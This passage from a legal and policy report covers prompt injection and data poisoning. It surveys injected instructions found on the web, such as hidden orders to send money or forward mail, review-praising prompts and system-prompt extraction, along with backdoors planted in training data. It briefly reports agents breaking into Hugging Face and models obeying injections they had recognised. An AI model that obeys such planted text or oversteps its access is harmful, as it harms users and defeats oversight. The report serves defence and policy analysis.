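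The trick works because the developer's rules, the recruiter's request and the engineer's profile all reach the model as one stream of text. Andrews (2026) explains in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* that nothing in that stream marks which instructions the model should follow. A database would store the profile without acting on it, but a language model has to interpret it, and a request for a recipe reads much the same whoever wrote it. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions from web pages, which makes models less likely to obey them but doesn't rule it out. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem permanently.

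A model may follow a document's instructions even when it notices something odd about the document. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that only software could find in the file. Both noticed that the document was odd but solved the sixth problem anyway. Their algebra was correct, but by answering the hidden question they let the document add to their task.

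Unlike poisoning, prompt injection leaves the model unchanged. If the engineer deletes her line, the next recruiter's assistant will write a normal email, unless an assistant has saved the instruction in its memory. The injection harms the user whose assistant obeys it, not everyone who uses the model.

How much harm such an instruction can do depends mostly on what the assistant is allowed to do. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that a browser AI "that can only summarize is low-risk". The recruiter's assistant can send email, so the same weakness that produced a recipe could expose the recruiter's correspondence.

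### What researchers have found on the web

Google searched several of Common Crawl's archives for known kinds of injected instruction and reported the results in April 2026. Most matches were harmless writing about prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles, so a keyword count would greatly exaggerate the problem. The real instructions included pranks, requests to add context to a summary, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base.

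In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for instructions to AI systems and checked the matches partly by hand. They found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other services that scan the internet brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The team queried those services for known phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures show how common the instructions are.

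| Apparent aim | Example | Instructions | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output | Return random numbers | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | Do not train on this page | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detect bots | Include a certain word in a form | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Unclear | Drop the current task | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, person or source | Give only a positive review | 1,521 | 9.9% |
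| Steal data | Reveal a secret | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions have several aims. People also copy one another's wording, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. A few sites can therefore distort the count. For example, 1,463 requests for the AI to tell a story came from two hosts.

Estimates of how many of these instructions are malicious vary widely. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, instructions to steal data or run harmful commands make up about 1% of the total. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that at least a third of the instructions it found belonged to its two most serious grades, which include scams, unauthorised payments and the destruction of data.

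Unit 42 drew on data from its own security monitoring, which may include more dangerous sites than a general crawl. It also graded each instruction by the harm it would cause if an AI obeyed, so even a feeble joke about deleting a database counts as critical. Google found such commands too, but thought they were unlikely to work and mostly came from people running experiments or playing pranks. The 1% figure is probably a better guide to the open web than Unit 42's data, which is more useful for showing the range of things attackers try.

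Some of those attempts plainly have criminal aims. Unit 42 found pages that told agents to send $5,000 to someone's PayPal account, and a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of that kind of hidden text fooling an advertising reviewer in use. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described a fake software manual that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the same site also tried to cheat human programmers.

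Text addressed to an AI system isn't suspicious in itself. Andrews examined the headers of 217 million web responses from September 2026. A server sends these lines with a page, but browsers don't display them. She found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems. Most of these headers pointed to a file or service for agents. Only 30 sites had headers intended to inject instructions, and 22 of those sites' attempts were pranks. Unit 42's own article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

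An instruction that people can't see isn't necessarily malicious. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the instructions in their study were invisible to people, but many of these were in headers or other parts of a page that browsers never show. An instruction concealed inside a visible document is more suspicious, because its author had to work to hide it from readers.

All these surveys miss private email and most social media. Khodayari and colleagues also searched for known phrases, mainly in English, and their search can miss sites that show instructions to AI agents but not to Common Crawl. Careful attackers are the most likely to escape such a search, so its count of data-theft attempts is a minimum.

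### How often assistants obey

Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions they had found, in four formats, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of trials, while proprietary commercial models did so in 0.6% of trials overall. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

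Some of the low figures are misleading. When models received a page with all its code and headers, they followed the instructions in it only 0.2% of the time, but about a quarter of those trials ended in errors because the input was too long. The researchers tested only models summarizing pages, not agents that can spend money or send files. If the 0.6% rate held for such agents, an instruction that 10,000 of them read would succeed about 60 times.

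Whether a page's instructions to an AI system are unauthorised can depend partly on what the user asked for. In October 2026, Andrews tested three Claude models on pages with instructions in their headers. The models ignored the instructions by default, but obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions. In those runs it is harder to call the site's instruction unauthorised, at least if it did nothing beyond what the user would expect.

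### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers that researchers post before a journal or conference accepts them. The authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Some of the instructions, written in text too small or too pale for a person to notice, told an AI to give only a positive review. One author defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI.

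That defence doesn't fit the wording of the instructions. Someone who wants to expose a lazy reviewer could ask the AI to include an unusual phrase and then report any review that contains it. An instruction to praise the paper leaves the reviewer undetected and gives the paper a better chance of acceptance. It also harms researchers competing for the same places with honest papers.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found hidden text meant to win a favourable review from AI in a handful of the papers it had accepted for 2025. It called this scientific misconduct, even though its rules forbade reviewers to use AI to write their reviews. The organisers compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer must refuse it. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but did not withdraw the papers, because the meeting was about a week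 away and people had probably made travel plans.

In its statement, ICML accepted hidden text that only detects AI-written reviews, and the organisers used it themselves for 2026. They added instructions to the papers they sent out, telling language models to put recognisable phrases in their reviews. They caught 506 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with them.

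The organisers and the dishonest authors used similar text, but the organisers' version did not influence the verdict on a paper. The organisers also ran the review process, and the reviewers had accepted its rules. The method still has drawbacks. A screen reader might read the hidden text aloud to a blind reviewer, and rejecting a paper punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about their colleague's review.

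Courts may soon need their own rules on hidden instructions to AI systems. Walsh (2026) reports in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white text on a white background, an old trick for deceiving search engines, has turned up in a US court filing. Lawyers have a duty of candour that ordinary website owners don't, so a court could punish a lawyer for hiding instructions to an opponent's or a judge's AI assistant, without having to decide whether the text was a computer crime.

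### Commands and damage under US law

The CFAA's damage offence covers transmitting "information" as well as a "command", so it hardly matters whether the engineer's request for a recipe is a command. Like any publisher whose page a crawler fetched, she could argue that she transmitted nothing. Someone who emailed the same request to the recruiter would have a weaker argument, because they chose to send it to that inbox.

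Damage is the larger obstacle, since the law requires impaired integrity or availability. The assistant that adds a recipe still works, and its next email will be normal. Treating an assistant as having lost its integrity because it took orders from a stranger would make a federal offence possible whenever someone deliberately misled a chatbot. Siva Kumar and colleagues found no damage in evasion, where an input fools a model without changing it, and misleading an assistant is much the same.

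A court would do better to look at what the assistant did next. If it deleted the recruiter's files, it damaged them. If it filled the recruiter's computer with text until the computer stopped working, it impaired the computer's availability. If it forwarded private mail to a stranger, the mail is still complete and usable, so the damage offence fits badly, even though this may be the worst of the three outcomes.

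The CFAA's access offences fit stolen mail better. The page's author had no right to read the recruiter's inbox and obtained its contents through an agent that did have access. It is less clear whether the author "accessed" a computer without ever logging in. When Amazon sued Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping assistant as a tool and its user as the person who accessed the store. A defendant could argue by analogy that the recruiter accessed the inbox. A prosecutor could answer that a tool's user is whoever is directing it, and that the page's author was directing the agent during the theft. The Amazon ruling doesn't settle the point, because nobody had hijacked the assistant in that case.

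British law has fewer gaps here. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A hidden instruction to forward someone's mail fits that wording quite closely, and the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that its author logged in or damaged anything.

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) is the most direct discussion of prompt injection under the CFAA. It mainly concerns people who test a model by typing instructions meant to get past its safeguards. It is unclear how the gates-up-or-down test from *Van Buren* applies to a tester who uses prompts to get past a model's refusal. The tester hasn't used a stolen password or entered a forbidden folder, but may have obtained something the owner tried to withhold.

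*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites Siva Kumar and colleagues for the point that the CFAA's application to attacks on AI "remains a significant open question". The uncertainty deters honest researchers more than thieves, who can also face charges for what they steal. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that the CFAA should remain an anti-hacking statute centred on technological barriers. That principle helps less with language models, because their training to refuse is a technical safeguard that works only some of the time.

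Someone who hides an instruction in a page is in a different legal position from a tester. The tester has an account and prompts the model directly, so the dispute is with the company that runs it. The page's author has no permission from the user whose assistant follows the instruction, so any theft of data is easier to call unauthorised. But the author never connects to the user's computer, so access is harder to prove.

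### OpenEvidence's lawsuits

US courts got a chance to answer part of this question in February 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and "dozens of 'prompt injection' attacks" to extract trade secrets from its system. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) compares the alleged method to giving a spy a truth serum. One alleged target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before users' questions. OpenEvidence sued under the CFAA, copyright law and contract law, among others.

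Pathway asked the court to throw the case out in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). After Doximity, another defendant in OpenEvidence's lawsuits, bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 but kept the right to bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.

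Chambers concludes that the Pathway case left its key issues unanswered. Neither of the related cases is likely to answer them now, because OpenEvidence settled both. It settled with a third competitor, Veracity Health, in the autumn of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and with Doximity a year later (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

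Even a ruling for OpenEvidence would have been a weak precedent against a web page. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of typing instructions into its private system with credentials Pathway had no right to use, whereas the engineer with the flan recipe only wrote on her own profile. A court could also have ruled against Pathway over the credentials alone, without addressing the prompts.

### Japan's offence of unauthorised commands

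The criminal offence in Article 168-2 of Japan's Penal Code fits prompt injection more naturally. It punishes anyone who, without legitimate grounds, creates or provides electronic records that make a computer act against its user's intention. The offender must intend the commands to run on another person's computer. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove damage, and the test depends on the intention of the user, who is usually the victim of an injected instruction. The maximum sentence is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, roughly $3,300.

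Such broad wording can also cover trivial conduct. In March 2019, police in Hyogo prefecture investigated people who had posted links to a page with a pop-up message that reappeared whenever a visitor dismissed it. They cautioned one of them, a 13-year-old girl. Visitors could usually escape by closing the tab, and the page did no lasting harm. Prosecutors later decided not to charge two men in the case. The page resembles one of Unit 42's mildest examples, a blog with a hidden request for AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

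The Supreme Court of Japan (2022) narrowed the offence in a case about Coinhive, a service that let websites earn cryptocurrency by using their visitors' computers for calculations. The defendant added Coinhive to his music website in 2017 without telling visitors or asking for their consent. The Tokyo High Court fined him 100,000 yen, but the Supreme Court acquitted him.

The court applied two tests, and a program has to fail both before it is criminal:

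1. Does the program do something that ordinary users should not be expected to recognise, given its name, its description and how people use it?
2. Is the program socially unacceptable, given what it does, how much it affects the computer and how people use it?

Coinhive failed the first test because most people in 2017 didn't know that a website could earn money this way. It passed the second because the program slowed visitors' computers too little for them to notice, stopped when they left the site, and had about the same effect as ordinary advertising software. The Supreme Court of Japan also gave weight to websites' need for income to publish information.

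These tests would sort injected instructions fairly sensibly. A recruiter doesn't expect a profile to change an email, so the flan recipe probably fails the first test, but a court would probably accept it under the second because it does so little harm. An order to forward private mail fails both tests.

The main doubt is whether a sentence in ordinary language is the kind of electronic record the law covers. Coinhive was program code, which runs the same way on any suitable computer. The flan request works only if a model treats it as an instruction, and most models usually won't. Article 168-2 also covers records that merely describe unauthorised commands, which may help a prosecutor, but the Coinhive judgment doesn't decide the point. The second test also leaves a lot to judges. The High Court and the Supreme Court disagreed about whether society should accept the same program, so a website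 owner could have trouble predicting how a court would rule.

### Five pages compared

The table compares five instructions by what happens if an assistant obeys them. The column for Japan is based on the assumption that a court would treat ordinary language as a command.

| Instruction | Result | CFAA | Japan's Article 168-2 | Most suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke: add a flan recipe | An odd email | No offence | Probably acceptable | Ignore it |
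| A notice: do not summarise this page | The user has to read the page | No offence | Probably acceptable | Tell the user about the notice |
| A plea: give this paper a good review | An unfair review | Probably no offence | Unclear | Misconduct proceedings |
| A request: recommend our kettle above others | A biased recommendation | Probably no offence | Unclear | Consumer law or removal from search |
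| An order: send the user's private mail | Stolen information | Possible access offence | Probably an offence | Prosecution, and tighter limits on the agent |

A joke can become more serious if the assistant reading it has more power. The engineer expects her joke to produce an email with a recipe, which a recruiter can laugh off or correct. If she had asked for a thousand emails, they could have blocked the recruiter's account, and the request would look more like an attack on the account's availability. A joke about deleting files is also risky, because its author can't know which agents will read it or what they can delete.

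Like a robots.txt file, a notice asking AI systems not to summarise a page states a wish. A visible notice also tells human readers what the author wants, so it has a strong claim to be protected speech. Obeying it can still hurt someone, such as a blind user who relies on an assistant to read and explain the page. If the assistant silently refuses, that person gets less than other visitors do. The assistant should at least report the notice and let the user decide. Google found a more aggressive version, which sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Its author went beyond refusing and tried to waste the resources of whoever ran the agent.

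The hidden plea for a good review misleads people who trust the review to be independent. The same is true when a job applicant hides a line telling an AI recruiter to rate the applicant as extremely qualified, which Unit 42 found on a personal website. A conference or an employer can deal with this under its own rules, and needs to show only that the author hid the text and why, not that any AI obeyed it. An applicant who openly writes "please consider me" hasn't deceived anyone, even if software reads the sentence first.

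A request to favour a product is harder to separate from advertising. A kettle maker may publish a visible line recommending its kettle to people in a hurry, and an assistant may reasonably pass that on as the maker's opinion. If the maker hides an instruction to rank its kettle first and the assistant follows it, the shopper thinks the assistant has compared the products. A regulator could treat that as deception whether or not the assistant was damaged. If the text makes an agent buy the kettle without the shopper's consent, the seller has taken money by deception, and wire fraud becomes a more natural charge than a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

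The order to send private mail is the only one of the five with no acceptable use on a public page. It gives human readers no information, and it resembles the trading signals in *Vartuli*, which lost their protection as speech because customers were meant to act on them without thinking. Whoever wrote the order can be guilty of an attempt even if every assistant refuses, as long as a prosecutor can prove that the writer meant it to work.

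That may be difficult to prove, because some requests for data are tests. Google's example of an attempt to steal data appeared to be a website author's experiment. Khodayari and colleagues also found 598 instructions that act as bait for bots, typically by getting an agent to contact an outside address and so reveal that it isn't human. A message that reveals only the agent's visit exposes far less of its user's information than one that includes the contents of an inbox. An investigator should therefore check what information the instruction asked for and where it would have gone. Researchers can avoid putting other people's mail at risk by using their own agent and inbox.

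## Choosing a line and acting on it

A regulator who wants one line between publishing and poisoning can choose from at least eight tests. The regulator could consider whether a page is false, whether its author meant to change a model, whether people can see the text, whether the text contains a command, whether the author controls the place where it appears, how large the campaign is, whether the author could foresee harm to others, or whether crawlers had a warning. With any one of these tests, the regulator would either condemn someone innocent or miss a serious attack.

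### Arguments for and against the tests

Falsity is a suitable test for anyone who wants a model to be accurate. A court can check whether a company recalled a kettle without asking what the author was thinking. But the test would count the man's honest mistake and a satirist's joke as poisoning, and it would miss a backdoor, because nonsense after an odd phrase is neither true nor false. The British law firm Penningtons Law defines poisoning in the data supply chain as "deliberate or accidental" corruption. That makes sense for a company buying an AI system, which suffers the same harm either way, but a prosecutor who used the definition would be accusing the man of poisoning over an honest mistake.

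The two kettle pages can be distinguished by whether the publisher intended to change a model, but not by their wording. The main weakness of this intent test is that it covers too much. A kettle maker who writes an accurate page hoping chatbots will quote it also intends to change what they say. Intent is also hard to prove, since few publishers announce it as openly as Poison Fountain's developer does.

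Text that people can't see is suspicious because its author has prevented readers from judging it. An analyst can often confirm that text is hidden by checking the page's code, without guessing at the author's motive. But much invisible text is innocent, such as picture descriptions for blind visitors and the phrases that conference organisers hid in papers to catch reviewers using AI. Checking for hidden text would also miss the woman's recall notice, which is visible to everyone.

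A rule against commands to software would restrict very little speech. An order to forward a user's mail gives human readers no information, and publishers rarely have a good reason to put one on a web page. But the rule would also cover robots.txt files and polite requests not to summarise a page, which are also instructions to software, and it would not cover false claims.

A test based on placement would be familiar to courts, which have long dealt with people who put things on other people's property. It would cover comments planted on strangers' blogs, which Graf and colleagues studied, and mislabelled photographs in a shared dataset. Nobody would have to prove an effect on a model. However, blogs and wikis invite strangers to contribute, so a court would need to check what the owner's rules allow. An attacker can also avoid the test by buying the property, such as an expired domain.

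Coordination and scale are good evidence of a campaign, because few people have an honest reason to run 40 sites about one kettle. Planted opinions also seem to need a lot of text to have any effect. But a backdoor needs far less, as Souly and colleagues showed by planting one with 250 documents. A limit on the number of documents that was low enough to catch theirs would also catch a charity whose 300 volunteers each posted a sincere warning.

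The test of foreseeable harm to third parties comes closest to the law's purpose. It explains why Cloudflare's accurate decoys are easier to defend than Poison Fountain's broken code, which can harm a programmer who never visited the site. On its own, though, the test is too strict, because the charity can foresee that even an accurate warning will reduce the manufacturer's sales.

A notice to crawlers is easy to post and lets a developer avoid the page. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a way to alter program code so that it still runs but is less useful for training. It recommends announcing the alteration in the dataset's documentation or licence and giving authorised users clean copies, and advises against using the method by default in collaborative open-source projects. The argument against judging publishers by whether they post a notice is that hardly any page carries one, so condemning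 every publisher without one would condemn most of the web. Nor would it work to excuse everyone who posts a notice, because a saboteur could post one and count on crawlers to ignore it.

### Eight cases

The table applies each test separately to eight cases. "Yes" means the page counts as poisoning under that test. The scale test uses a limit of 100 pages. The table assumes that the illustrator who uses Nightshade has announced the alterations and barred training crawlers, and that nobody else has given crawlers a warning. The backdoor consists of 250 visible pages on its author's own sites, each pairing an odd phrase with nonsense.

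| Test | Honest kettle error | Joke recall | Charity's 300 warnings | Nightshade paintings | Poison Fountain | Woman's false recall | Hidden order to send mail | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meant to change a model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invisible to people | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
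| Gives a command | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| On property the author doesn't control | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 100 pages or more | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Foreseeable harm to others | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| No notice to crawlers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Satire and honest error both fail the tests of falsity and notice, and honest error also fails the test of foreseeable harm. Protest is harder to classify because protesters do such different things. The charity fails the tests of scale, harm and notice, the illustrator fails the tests of intent and visibility, and Poison Fountain fails six of the eight tests.

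The falsity, visibility, command and placement tests do not catch the backdoor. The harm test gives no clear answer, because the harm depends on what the trigger makes the model do. The placement test catches none of the eight, since every author published on their own site or with the site owner's agreement.

Intent is the only test that allows the honest error, the joke and the charity while still prohibiting the backdoor. However, it misses the instruction telling an AI agent to send mail, because that instruction doesn't change the model. A regulator can fix this by asking whether the author meant to change what any AI system does, including an agent that reads the page without being trained on it.

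### Combining the tests

The pair that best fits the cases in the table is this wider version of intent combined with lack of notice. Under it, the first four cases count as publishing and the last four as poisoning. But it would also count a kettle maker's accurate page written for chatbots as poisoning, because the kettle maker has the intent and gives no notice. And the woman's act would no longer count as poisoning if she added three lines to her robots.txt file, although the manufacturer would lose just as many sales.

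A test that combines intent with foreseeable harm works better, provided that "harm" excludes losses caused by true information. Under this test, the accurate advertisement is allowed, but the woman's notice, Poison Fountain and the order to send mail are not. The verdict on the backdoor and Nightshade depends on the facts of each case, which seems right, because a trigger that makes an agent run harmful commands is far more serious than one that produces gibberish after a phrase nobody types. A notice to crawlers would be evidence of the author's purpose but not a complete defence.

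Another possible pair is intent and invisibility. It would not cover the woman's notice or the visible backdoor, but an investigator could use it to decide which pages to examine first, because invisible text is relatively easy to find.

All four groups with a stake in the rule would probably object to the combination of intent and harm:

- Developers can't see intent in a page, and the rule ignores the cost of cleaning their data when nobody else suffers.
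- Artists would remain at some risk for using Nightshade, even against a company that ignored their refusal.
- Open-web advocates would worry about investigations into the motives of people who criticise AI. Some, like Tori Noble of EFF, would also resist giving legal weight to notices addressed to crawlers.
- Security agencies want bad data removed whoever wrote it, and the joint guidance from the NSA and its partners would exclude even the man's page.

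Much of this disagreement arises because the groups have different decisions in mind. An agency that wants a clean dataset doesn't need to know whether an author deserves punishment.

### Three thresholds

It makes more sense to set a separate threshold for each decision than to look for one definition that suits them all.

| Decision | What it requires | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a page from a corpus | Reasonable suspicion | A filter's score, the site's history, copies elsewhere, a public report about the site |
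| Win a civil claim | Wrongful conduct and a loss it caused | A dated copy of the page, proof of who wrote it and what they knew, chatbot logs, cancelled orders |
| Convict someone of a crime | Intent, damage and lack of right | Messages or payments, the author's own tests of a trigger, models trained with and without the pages |

A developer can act on suspicion because publishers generally have no right to be included in its training data. A wrong decision does the publisher little harm, and the developer doesn't need to find out who the publisher is.

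In a civil case, a US or British court usually asks whether the claim is more likely true than not. The manufacturer could meet that standard against the woman if her messages showed that she knew there had been no recall, and if a shop had cancelled an order after a chatbot cited her page. The page's influence would be easier to prove if the chatbot had retrieved it than if the chatbot had been trained on it, because the answer may then contain a link to the page. A false page would usually not be enough without a provable loss.

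A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the evidence has to exclude innocent explanations. If whoever wrote the backdoor pages had repeatedly typed the trigger phrase into new models to see whether it worked, those tests would be strong evidence of purpose. To prove damage, an expert could compare models trained with and without the pages, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiments. To prove an attempt, the prosecutor would have to show a serious step towards causing damage, but not that damage occurred.

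The lack-of-right element protects people who have permission. If a developer hires a tester to plant a backdoor in a trial corpus, the tester intends to change the model and succeeds, but commits no crime. This element is much harder to apply to someone who publishes on their own site.

Separate thresholds also resolve a difficulty that Calo and colleagues acknowledge in their proposals. They want to stop prosecutors from stretching hacking law to cover tricks against AI, but they also want companies to build systems that resist those tricks. They suggest that the FTC could treat poor resistance to known attacks as an unfair business practice without treating the tricks as hacking. A developer could then be at fault for training on the woman's page even though she committed no computer crime.

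### Why a filter's flag can't support an accusation

Poisoned pages are probably rare, so even an excellent filter will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose a corpus of one billion pages contains 1,000 poisoned pages. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent pages would flag 990 poisoned pages and about one million innocent ones.

- Poisoned pages flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
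- Innocent pages flagged: 0.001 × 999,999,000 = 999,999
- Chance that a flagged page is poisoned: 990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%

It is worthwhile for a developer to drop every flagged page, since this removes about a thousandth of the corpus and leaves only ten poisoned pages. But if every page had a different author, a prosecutor who charged whoever wrote each flagged page would accuse about 1,010 innocent people for each guilty one.

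The filter's overall accuracy hides this problem. Calo and colleagues describe a medical test that calls every patient healthy and is nearly always right because the disease is rare. In this corpus, a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9999% of the pages, compared with 99.9% for the good filter, but it would catch no poison.

If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 980 of the poisoned pages and about 1,000 of the innocent ones. A page that both filters flagged would still be slightly more likely to be innocent than poisoned. Real filters often score similar features of a page, so their mistakes overlap and a second filter helps even less. An accusation needs another kind of evidence, such as a payment or a message.

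A developer can tolerate losing innocent pages only if they are spread across many subjects, and they may not be. When Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation through the filters used for FineWeb, a public corpus, only 0.3% survived, compared with 13.0% of Poison Fountain's imitations. A developer should therefore check samples of the pages it drops from each subject.

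### Responses by developers, site owners and victims

The most useful step before any dispute is to record where each page came from and when. The joint guidance recommends a signed database in which staff can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. It also recommends storing a hash of each item, a short code that changes if the item does. The hash can show whether someone altered a page after the developer collected it, but not whether the page was already deceptive. The guidance acknowledges that crawled pages have no trusted original to compare them with.

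Such records can still show what a crawler collected. When Zhang and colleagues found a Nepenthes page in FineWeb, its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second, so both copies came from the same visit. Companies that buy data should ask for similar evidence. Penningtons Law advises them to keep a register of every dataset's origin and to specify in the contract how quickly the supplier must report an incident.

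Filtering by source can supplement filtering by content. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public posts in which people reveal the addresses of their traps, but a list made from those posts would be far from complete. No post in the study had disclosed two sites run by the developer of the crawler trap Iocaine, but those sites accounted for 4,353 documents in Common Crawl, or 88.5% of all the captured output from these tools.

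Language models aren't yet a good substitute for human checkers. The researchers asked six models to find errors in Poison Fountain's output and measured how well they agreed with human checkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human checkers scored 0.92 when compared with each other. Developers can also check code by confirming that the functions it calls exist and running it to see whether it works.

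The joint guidance calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison. Adding clean data may work against a planted opinion, but probably not against a backdoor, because the 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well in much larger corpora.

The guidance advises websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, to take their snapshots in a random order or to hold back recent edits until someone has reviewed them. Either measure makes it harder to time a false edit so that a snapshot captures it.

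For agents, the developer's priority should be to keep text from web pages separate from the user's request and treat it as information, not as orders. Models don't reliably keep the two apart, so an agent that has read an unfamiliar page should also ask the user before it sends mail, spends money or deletes files. This protects the user even if no filter flags the page.

Publishers need some way to challenge a mistake. A developer can't write to the owners of a million flagged pages, but it could let site owners look up whether it has excluded their whole site, give a general reason, and have a person review any objection. Appeals matter most in search, because a repair guide that disappears from search answers may lose most of its visitors, while leaving it out of a training corpus does its author little harm.

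Someone who finds a page like the woman's should save a dated copy and the chatbot's answer, then report both to the chatbot's provider and the site's host. Reports let a provider connect incidents that look trivial on their own. If the page contains criminal instructions for an AI agent, the police need the same records.

A lawsuit is usually the last resort, because removing the page from search is faster and cheaper. Suing makes more sense when the author keeps republishing the claim or the loss is large. The manufacturer should ask the developer early to preserve its logs, since the developer may otherwise delete the only evidence that buyers saw the false answer.

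### Proposals on who bears the duty

Recent proposals, like the AI Act, focus on the companies that build and run AI systems. Three US bills appeared in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to create security standards for agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go further and make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

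A law of that kind has to specify who is responsible when a stranger's web page misleads the agent. If it doesn't, a developer could face charges for an attack that the page's author planned. The FTC approach that Calo and colleagues suggest avoids this because it depends only on whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would remove some obstacles to lawsuits by third parties against AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It might therefore help the kettle's manufacturer, which has never been the developer's customer. The manufacturer might prefer to sue a large company whose chatbot repeated the false recall, since the woman may have no money. A court would then have to decide how much checking it can reasonably expect of the developer.

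State laws cover only much larger harms. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reports that four of the ten bills had become law as of 24 August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Among other things, these laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The catastrophes that developers must plan for under these laws generally involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

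New York's law applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out small companies and university laboratories. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The bill had not had a hearing by late August.

Other bills would improve the evidence. The Washington State Legislature's *HB 2503* would require developers to publish documentation about their training data, except for some systems, such as those used only for security. A separate proposal in The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* would let copyright owners demand training records from a developer. If the developer refused, a court would presume the developer had trained on the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

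That proposal would not suit the kettle dispute well. The demand could cover only works the claimant owns, so the woman could find out whether a developer had used her page, but the manufacturer could not. To help victims of poisoning, a lawmaker would have to extend the right to people harmed by a page they didn't write.

Britain may improve its reporting of AI security incidents. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed on 19 October 2026, would help the government learn how these incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further rules would set out the details later. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee thought the bill's security standards were too weak. A major vote was due on 24 November.

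### Protection for security researchers

Someone who studies poisoning may need to publish test pages to see which ones reach a training corpus, and this can look much like an attack. Researchers often say that legal risk deters them. An article in Lawfare lists websites' terms of service first among their concerns, followed by the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, copyright law on access controls, defamation, the UK Computer Misuse Act and fraud.

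In the United States, researchers' main protection from prosecution is a Department of Justice policy. CyberScoop notes that the department announced four years ago that it would no longer seek CFAA charges for good-faith security research. But researchers can't enforce the policy in court, as disclose.io points out, and it doesn't stop companies from suing them. None of the ten state bills disclose.io reviewed contains a safe harbour for researchers.

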